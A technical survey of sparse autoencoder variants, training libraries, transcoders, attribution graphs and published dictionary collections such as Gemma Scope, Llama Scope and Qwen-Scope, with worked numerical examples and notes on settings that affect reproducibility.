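*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses a problem caused by optimizing for sparsity, which is that an SAE can activate fewer latents by distorting what they represent. In *absorption*, a general latent doesn't activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with E may not activate on "Elephant" if that word has its own latent. In *composition*, the SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle". Larger dictionaries make both problems worse because they have room for more special cases.

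A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first $m_1$ latents, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{j} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m_j} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$$

SAELens' example Matryoshka SAE uses widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* explains that the smallest level can only use the first group of latents, so these have to capture general features. The paper reports that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations worse than BatchTopK SAEs but have a similar effect on the language model's loss.

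Narrow inner levels cause a different error, *hedging*, in which a latent mixes several correlated features because there are too few latents to separate them. SAELens' developers warn against making these levels very narrow. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lets gradients flow between levels because, in toy models, hedging and absorption pulled the encoder in opposite directions, which reduced the hedging.

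Implementations can also differ in when they select the active latents. The example in SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* applies TopK separately at each level. For the input (3, 4), with $k = 1$ and an inner level of two latents, the inner level keeps the activation of 4 and the full dictionary keeps the activation of 5. If the code instead selected once over the full dictionary, the inner level would have no active latents and would reconstruct the input as (0, 0). SAELens changed its built-in Matryoshka code in October 2025 to match another library, dictionary_learning, so SAEs trained before and after the change may differ even with the same settings.

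### Matching pursuit

A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

For the input (4, 3), the three directions have dot products of 4, 3 and 4.8. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 4 and 4.8 and reconstructs (6.88, 3.84), which is 3 away from the input. Matching pursuit first takes the third latent at 4.8 and subtracts its contribution, leaving (1.12, −0.84). The largest remaining dot product is now 1.12, for the first latent, so the reconstruction is (4, 3.84), which is 0.84 away from the input. The subtraction prevents the double counting that affects the other encoders.

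Each matching pursuit step takes about as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. If the user sets no limit, SAELens allows as many steps as the activation has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* reports that training on that model without limits could take over 100 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE. Limits on the number of steps and the remaining error reduced this to about 24 hours.

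The matching pursuit SAEs in that post had no dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, and they reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0. They did worse on tests of the latents themselves, and the post recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for practical work. The post covers a few SAEs at one layer and does not claim to be rigorous.

SAELens' documentation and the post differ on how to make the encoder run a fixed number of steps, as the library Overcomplete does: the documentation sets `stop_on_duplicate_support` to `True`, and the post sets it to `False`. Judging by the name, `True` would stop the encoder early whenever it picked the same latent twice, so `False` seems to fit better. Anyone repeating this kind of experiment should report the value they used.

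### A training run in SAELens

SAELens supports all the variants above. Its developers now label the standard, Gated and TopK versions as legacy, recommend BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and describe Matryoshka as state of the art but harder to set up. Their tutorial shows how to train a standard SAE on a one-layer model that was trained on children's stories.

The researcher first chooses a hook point, here `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the model's only MLP. Activations at this point have 1,024 dimensions, and the SAE's input size must match. If TransformerLens doesn't support a model, SAELens can load the Hugging Face version. The researcher then specifies the hook point by its Hugging Face name, such as `transformer.h.1` for GPT-2's second layer.

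SAELens loads the model through TransformerLens' older class, and its developers advise switching off the default centring of weights in most cases. Anyone who uses the SAE later should load the model the same way.

SAELens runs the model on text in pieces of 256 tokens, collects the activations in a buffer, and shuffles the buffer before drawing training batches. Without shuffling, each batch would cover only a few texts, and many of its activations would be similar because they came from neighbouring tokens.

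The tutorial also normalises the activations with a setting called `expected_average_only_in`, which multiplies them all by one constant to give them a standard average length. Tokens with unusually long activations still have unusually long ones afterwards.

Training takes 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million tokens in total. The SAE has 16,384 latents, and $\lambda$ rises from zero to 5 over the first 1,500 steps. The optimiser is Adam, and the learning rate falls during the last fifth of the run. One sentence in the documentation gives the batch size as 4,096 × 256 tokens, but the tutorial's arithmetic and the description of the setting both support 4,096.

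SAELens saves an SAE's weights with a configuration file. People who upload an SAE to Hugging Face normally include the training settings too, so others can copy them. SAELens' developers recommend starting with these settings, because the library's defaults may not be the best for a real model.

Version 6, which piwheels' *sae-lens* dates to 14 July 2025, changed several of these settings. According to SAELens' migration guide, the decoder bias now always starts at zero; users could previously choose how to set it. Version 6 also removed "ghost grads", an older way to revive dead latents. For JumpReLU, the default bandwidth rose from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. If a paper reports using SAELens' defaults without giving the version, readers may therefore not know which settings it used.

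### Storing activations or recomputing them

To try ten values of $\lambda$, a researcher can either run the language model ten times or run it once and store the activations. At 32-bit precision, an activation with 1,024 dimensions takes 4,096 bytes, so storing the activations for the small tutorial run would take about 500 gigabytes.

At the other extreme, Goodfire collected activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. One layer's activations on 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or around 11 kilobytes per token. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines needed about six hours. It ran the model on existing text instead of having it generate text, which is much faster because the model can process many tokens at once. Goodfire estimates that useful SAEs for smaller models need only tens of millions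 of tokens.

SAELens can store activations on disk, and its developers stress that the settings for collecting and training must then match. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library, sparsify, that always recomputes activations, which needs no storage at any model size but makes it slower to try several settings. EleutherAI contrasts sparsify with libraries such as SAELens that cache activations, though caching is off by default in SAELens.

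### Other training libraries

The dictionary_learning library is for people who want to change the training method. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends it for experiments because a new kind of SAE fits in a single file of about 350 lines. The library reads activations through NNsight and has eight tested implementations. Training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B, for 200 million tokens, took about six hours on a consumer GPU and cost about $1.20. Karvonen acknowledges that the library isn't optimised for large models.

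sparsify goes the other way, with few options and support for many GPUs. It uses TopK, and EleutherAI doesn't plan to add the L1 penalty. By default it trains on the residual stream and sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so an SAE with four times as many latents gets half the learning rate. If researchers use this default to compare dictionary sizes, they change the learning rate along with the size.

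The library *e2e_sae*, which Dan Braun maintains, can change what the SAE is trained to preserve. The ordinary loss compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, so it treats two errors of the same length alike even if only one of them affects the model's prediction. The *end-to-end* loss instead inserts $\hat{x}$ into the model and compares the resulting prediction $\hat{p}$ with the original $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

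KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. The model could reach the same prediction through different computations in later layers, so a third option also penalises errors in those layers' activations. Both alternatives require running the rest of the model at every training step, so stored activations from one layer aren't enough. sparsify now has an experimental end-to-end option too.

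*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that covers the whole process, from collecting activations to labeling concepts and estimating how much each one matters to the output. It reads activations through NNsight and gets most of its 15 methods for learning concepts from Overcomplete. The 15 methods include standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and matching pursuit SAEs, and older methods such as principal component analysis and clustering, so a researcher can compare an SAE with a simpler method on the same activations. For text classifiers, Poché and colleagues recommend using only the activation at the special token that summarizes the input, so that the latents describe whole texts instead of single tokens.

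Prisma, also called ViT-Prisma, trains SAEs on vision transformers. According to Poché and colleagues' comparison, it includes quality metrics but no way to estimate a latent's importance to the output.

| Library | Kinds of SAE | Source of activations | Default or recommended setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAELens | seven, including all the variants above | TransformerLens or Hugging Face | k = 100 for TopK and BatchTopK; constant learning rate |
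| dictionary_learning | eight, including Gated, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | NNsight | BatchTopK recommended |
| sparsify 1.3.0 | TopK, with GroupMax as an experiment | Hugging Face, recomputed each time | residual stream; learning rate falls with size |
| e2e_sae 2.1.1 | local, end-to-end or mixed loss | TransformerLens | user chooses the loss in a configuration file |
| Interpreto, mostly through Overcomplete | five, plus older methods | NNsight | tokens for text generation, summary token for classifiers |
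| Prisma | SAEs for vision models | vision transformers | – |

### Settings that change the result

SAE variants can only be compared fairly if their other settings match. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* describes a set of SAEs trained for this purpose with standardised settings, covering seven variants, three sizes and six levels of sparsity. Papers that train their own SAEs often leave out some of the settings below.

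The effect of the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by $s$ multiplies the squared error by $s^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $s$. The same $\lambda$ then acts like $\lambda / s$ on the original activations, so it removes fewer latents in a layer whose activations have larger norms. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports inconsistent L0 values across layers when training on several at once. The vision library saev adjusts both the mean and the norm of activations by default, according to OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data.config*.

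Scaling also matters after training, because the user must apply the same constant or use weights that already include it. Suppose training halved the activations and ended with a threshold of 4.5. The input (3, 4) should become (1.5, 2), which gives the third latent a pre-activation of 2.5 and leaves it off. A user who forgets to halve the input gets a pre-activation of 5, which turns the latent on. OpenMOSS's training library avoids this mistake by folding the constant into the weights by default.

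The length of the decoder's directions also affects the penalty. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's L1 penalty, so training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer. Some code prevents this by fixing their length at 1. Since version 6, SAELens has instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. Latent values from the two methods aren't directly comparable, since a value of 5 along a direction of length 1 contributes as much as 2.5 along a direction of length 2. SAELens' matching pursuit SAEs start with directions of length 1, but the length can change during training, and in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* it fell below 1 for the sparser SAEs.

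Bias handling also varies. SAELens can subtract the decoder bias before encoding, as in the formula at the start of this section, or leave the input unchanged. In the worked example, subtracting a decoder bias of (1, 1) would change the input to (2, 3) and the pre-activations to 2, 3 and 3.6. These are all below a threshold of 4.5, so every latent would be off. The original matching pursuit method has no decoder bias, but SAELens adds one by default.

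The first token of a text often has a far longer activation vector than the rest. Suppose the first token's vector has length 3,000 and the other 255 tokens' vectors have length 100. If the SAE makes the same relative error on all of them, the first token accounts for about 78% of the total squared error. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, its share falls to 47%. Researchers should therefore report whether they trained on first tokens and whether each piece of text began with the model's special start marker.

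These long activations also make numerical precision matter. Goodfire trained the same SAE design on a layer of Gemma 2 2B with eleven combinations of precision settings, holding out sequence-start positions as a test. Storing Adam's running averages at low precision worsened results on these rare, large inputs but not on typical ones, so an average over all tokens could hide the problem. SAELens' developers have also found that SAEs often train poorly in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but they don't know why.

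Context length also affects which latents an SAE learns. An SAE trained on 256-token pieces of text never receives an activation that depends on something 1,000 tokens earlier, so it has no examples from which to learn a latent for that dependence. SAELens' developers report that longer contexts produce better SAEs but slow training. Their examples use 128, 256 and 512 tokens, while EleutherAI's examples for Llama 3 8B use 2,048.

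The choice of text limits the dictionary in the same way. By default, sparsify trains on a sample of the training data for SmolLM2, a small language model. SAELens' tutorial uses children's stories, and the matching pursuit comparison used The Pile, a large, mixed collection of text. An SAE trained only on children's stories is unlikely to contain a latent for Python error messages, so the absence of one wouldn't mean that the language model lacks that feature.

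## Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Suppose an MLP helps a model get from "Dallas" to "Texas". An SAE on the MLP's input may have a latent for Dallas, and an SAE on its output may have one for Texas, but neither SAE describes how the MLP gets from one to the other.

Tracing the step through neurons is hard. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an SAE latent typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. They use a *transcoder* instead, which has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

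$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the decoder's output. If (1, 0) stands for Dallas and (0, 1) for Texas, one latent can read the first direction and write the second. Its encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder determines what it then adds to the residual stream.

### Four kinds of dictionary

The transcoder above covers one layer. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, predict the MLP output $y^\ell$ of layer $\ell$ from the latents $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to it:

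$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all the latent's output vectors joined together, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

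A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and others proposed in 2024, reads activations from several layers and reconstructs them from one shared set of latents. It resembles an SAE that spans several layers, so it can use one latent, instead of one per layer, to represent a feature that persists through the residual stream. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the activations of two models to find what the models share.

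| Dictionary | Input | Target | Reconstruction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | one activation | the same activation | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ |
| Per-layer transcoder | input of one MLP | output of that MLP | $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream, one layer per latent | MLP outputs of all layers | $\sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2$ |
| Crosscoder | activations from several layers or models | the same activations | $\sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - \hat{x}^\ell \rVert^2$ |

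Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each latent needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

### From a prompt to a graph

An *attribution graph* shows which latents were active on one prompt and how strongly each directly affected the others and the output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds such graphs. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

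The library first replaces every MLP with its transcoder. With this step alone, errors would build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this replacement on an 18-layer research model, using their largest cross-layer transcoder set, which has 10 million latents. The most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

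Circuit-tracer adds an error term at each layer and token. If the MLP writes (2, 5) and the transcoder predicts (2, 4), the error term is (0, 1), and adding it restores the MLP's exact output. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the version without error terms a full replacement model and the version with them a local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local version behaves like the original model only on the prompt that supplied the error terms.

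The only non-linear steps left outside the latents are the softmax that sets the attention weights and the division in each normalisation. The library freezes both at the values they had on the prompt. Attention heads still move information between tokens, but with fixed weights. The input to every latent is therefore a linear function of the earlier latents, error terms and token embeddings.

The graph has a node for each of these and for each likely next token. The edge from latent $s$ to node $t$ is

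$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} (d_s^{\ell})^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up all the routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and the sum runs over the layers before $t$.

Suppose a Texas latent at the "Dallas" token has an activation of 4 and writes in the direction (0, 1). One head carries this to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the logit for "Austin" reads the direction (0, 1.5), the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. One backward pass from a target node gives all the edges into it, so the computation required grows with the number of active latents. By default, circuit-tracer starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer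 if they cover 95% of the probability.

### Influence, pruning and the two scores

The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled edges, with a row for each target, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

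$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence $I_s$ is its entry in the row of $B$ for the predicted token, averaged by probability if there are several tokens.

In the example, suppose the Texas latent gets 3 from the "Dallas" embedding and 1 from an error term. The "Austin" logit gets 3 from the Texas latent, 1 directly from the embedding and −1 from another error term. After scaling, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 for the latent, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the logit. The embedding's influence on the logit is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, and the error terms' influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. An error term that lowers the logit counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

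The *replacement score* is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I_s}{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_s}$$

The *completeness score* instead looks at the inputs of each latent and output node. It measures the share that doesn't come from error terms, and weights each node by its importance:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t (I_t + p_t)(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t (I_t + p_t)}$$

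Here $p_t$ is the token's probability if node $t$ is an output token and zero otherwise, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error terms. In the example, $R = 0.65$ and $C = (1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.75)/1.6$, or about 0.78. Completeness is higher because it counts a well-explained last step even if an earlier step is unexplained.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and by default keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it, then removes weak edges in a similar way. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. A pruned graph's scores count the removed nodes as errors, so the scores depend on the pruning threshold. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, while the default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70.

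Even the default graph usually has several nodes for the same idea, so the researcher groups them into *supernodes*. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" supernode contains six latents from different layers. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method that aims to reduce the manual work.

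Error terms are a serious weakness of these graphs, because they have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### Testing the Texas latents

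The graph suggests that Gemma goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test this, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set California latents, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. They applied the change in layers 16 to 21 and let the later layers change in response. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer with a probability of 0.303.

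In the same paper, Hanna and colleagues also tested the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". Gemma normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA", but when they multiplied the Spanish latents by −2, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The paper's evaluation consists of these two case studies, both on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers tested the software on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools, but they report no replacement or completeness scores.

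The Dallas example would be harder to repeat from the paper than it looks. The prompt in the chart of probabilities, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", differs from the one in the text. According to the text, the graph uses a cross-layer set of 2.5 million latents, or nearly 100,000 per layer, but the linked graph seems to use a different set. All the latents pinned there have numbers below 16,384. Number 5943 in layer 21, which is grouped under capital cities in the graph, matches a latent that Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, labels "cities" in a per-layer set of about 16,384 latents. Looking up the same number in the cross-layer set would probably lead to an unrelated latent.

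Interventions also confirm less of a graph than they seem to. Ameisen and colleagues explain that changing one latent is almost certain to affect the next as the graph predicts, because the edge between them measures exactly that linear effect. The real test is whether the effects further along also match the graph. Researchers often need large factors such as −4 to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

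Broader tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers.

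The software now supports more models and dictionaries. When Lin launched the tool on Neuronpedia in June 2025, it covered only Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia later announced version 0.2 of circuit-tracer and open cross-layer transcoders, along with interventions and Qwen3 4B graphs on the website. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report support for per-layer TopK transcoders, including a set from researchers at Meta. Graphs built with TopK transcoders also omit competition within a layer, where one latent drops out of the top K because another's activation rose above its own.

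### Whether the replacement takes the same route

A dictionary could predict every MLP output correctly but compute it differently from the model. Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely because a latent in an early layer can write what a later MLP would have computed in several steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model of logical operations with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. Representing Dallas, then Texas, then Austin takes two or three active latents, while one early latent that writes the later results directly may incur a smaller penalty. The paper provides only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

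Ameisen and colleagues noticed that their cross-layer graph may misrepresent the model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other through many layers. The cross-layer graph collapses the Copenhagen latents into layer 1, which makes it easier to read but removes the mutual reinforcement.

This kind of shortening can raise the replacement score. If each step loses 20% of its input to error terms, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. On one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries had almost equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. A higher replacement score may therefore partly reflect shorter paths, whether or not the model uses those paths.

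In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how much transcoders add beyond the model's own neurons. They searched 13 open per-layer transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In late layers, such latents typically account for around half of all latent activations.

They also compared how each transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their matrices of derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same using the neuron-like latents alone, but only about 0.05 using the remaining latents. So most of the latents that aren't copies of neurons seem to help predict the MLP's output without responding to input changes the way the MLP does.

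Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders as a replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they added a trained linear map to the output of the strongest neurons. With the map, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

Transcoders represent some things that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The latent's top example was the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never was. They doubt whether the model uses all the concepts found this way. Their tests cover small input changes, not large interventions, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders comes from only two sets.

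### Why a head looks where it does

Because attention is frozen, the graph leaves out the main step in some behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model completes with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that an induction head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show why the model chose 1945.

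Researchers can extend the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, the attention score between two tokens is a product of their residual streams, $x_q^T W x_k$, where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each stream is a sum of parts, the score splits into one term for every pair:

$$x_q^T W x_k = \sum_{i,j} c_i^T\, W\, c'_j$$

One term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 parts at each token, there are 10,000 pairs, so the software has to pick out the largest. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses these interactions to explain attention patterns and adds them to attribution graphs.

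OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with many narrow heads, only a few of which are active at each token. The aim is to separate behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. One Lorsa dictionary on Neuronpedia, for layer 13 of Qwen3 1.7B, has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active at each token.

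OpenMOSS calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a *complete replacement model*. It is complete in the sense that it covers both kinds of layer, although both dictionaries only approximate the original. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a Lorsa node in a graph lists the latents and pairs of latents that contributed most to where the node attends. For "Aunt Sally", this list could in principle show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

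There is still little evidence that this works. The 2025 version of the Lorsa paper describes an early trial that replaced both kinds of layer in a two-layer transformer and recovered a clear induction circuit. The researchers found no behaviour more interesting than this, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. Neuronpedia now generates the graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt, but neither its page nor the announcement by Lin and colleagues gives scores or intervention results. The graphs offer explanations of attention that circuit-tracer's standard graphs lack, but those explanations still need testing on the original model.

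### One file format for different graphs

Neuronpedia accepts graphs from any tool that saves them in its JSON format, which Lin based on Anthropic's original files. A validator reports missing fields and other errors. Early uploads included a GPT-2 Small graph from Goodfire and a GELU-4L graph from EleutherAI. Other software can read the same files. For example, circuit-motifs searches them for recurring patterns of connections.

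The format lets people browse all these graphs in one interface, but it doesn't give their nodes or edges a common meaning. Latent 5943 is a different latent in each dictionary, as the Dallas graph shows. Graphs from circuit-tracer normally explain a token's logit, whereas those in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explain the score of a probe for a concept, so edge weights can't be compared between the two.

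Pruning rules differ too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges whose own weight is below a cutoff, while circuit-tracer keeps edges according to their influence on the output. A weak edge into an important node might survive only under circuit-tracer's rule. Two groups comparing how a model handles the Dallas prompt need the same model version, dictionary, target and pruning settings. To compare dictionaries instead, they should keep everything else fixed and calculate both scores before pruning.

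## Published dictionaries and the labels on their latents

Two groups can compare their results latent by latent only if they use the same dictionary, usually a published one. The developer of dictionary_learning trained six small dictionaries for about $1.20, but an analysis that follows a computation through a model may need a dictionary at every layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight TPU chips, Google's equivalent of GPUs, took 45 milliseconds to train a dictionary of 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, not counting the time to run the language model. The team released over 2,000 dictionaries. The project used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

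Few university groups could repeat this. A published dictionary also comes with quality measurements and often a label for each latent. Other researchers can look up any latent a paper mentions. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) hope open collections will give the field a "common language".

### The main collections

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. The two smaller models have separate dictionaries at each layer for the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output and the residual stream. Wider dictionaries generally trained on more tokens, with 4 billion for 16,384 latents, 8 billion for intermediate sizes and 16 billion for about a million latents.

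*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for five Gemma 3 models, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection on 19 December. It adds *skip transcoders*, which include a trained linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents don't have to represent the part of the MLP that is already linear. It also includes crosscoders that span four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The team made a second version of each dictionary for the instruction-tuned models by training the first version further on chat data.

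Llama Scope covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 32 layers has SAEs at three places and a transcoder, all in two widths, for a total of 256 dictionaries. He et al. trained them with TopK and then converted them to a fixed threshold.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models but only the residual stream. It has two dictionaries for every layer, or 544 in total. For five of the models, the two dictionaries differ only in L0 (50 or 100). For the other two models, the dictionary with the higher L0 is also four times as wide, so comparing the two dictionaries can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

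According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen dictionaries were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope. A latent that should activate on one token in a million would have about 500 examples in that much text, compared with 8,000 in 8 billion tokens. The Qwen dictionaries may therefore have learned rare latents less well, though nobody seems to have tested the two collections for this.

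| Collection | Models | Places in the model | Types | Latents per dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU SAEs, one set of transcoders | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | 16,384 to about 1 million |
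| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK SAEs and transcoders, converted to thresholds | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | residual stream | TopK SAEs | 32,768 to 131,072 |

Smaller releases fill some of the gaps. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has one dictionary for each of the model's 64 layers, each trained on 110 million tokens of code. These smaller releases are less consistently documented. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested several public dictionaries for the small Pythia models and found that one release did not state its training budget.

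### Finding the same latent again

A SAELens user loads a Gemma Scope dictionary by giving the name of a release, such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, and the name of a dictionary within it, such as `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`.

The release name contains the collection, the model (`pt` means the pretrained version) and the hook point (`res` means the residual stream). The second name adds the layer and the width. A number from 0 to 16,383 identifies one latent.

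The names don't include the sparsity. Gemma Scope has several dictionaries with different L0 values for each combination of model, layer, place and width, and "canonical" marks the one that users get by default. The word doesn't mean that the model has 16,384 natural features at layer 12. Gemma Scope offers seven widths at that layer, and every dictionary there has a latent numbered 5,000. These will nearly always be different latents, so a paper should report the L0 value as well as the word "canonical".

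Defaults also differ between collections. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for studies of a model's behaviour. The same width can also have different names, as with "128K" in Llama Scope and "131k" on Neuronpedia, which both mean 131,072 latents.

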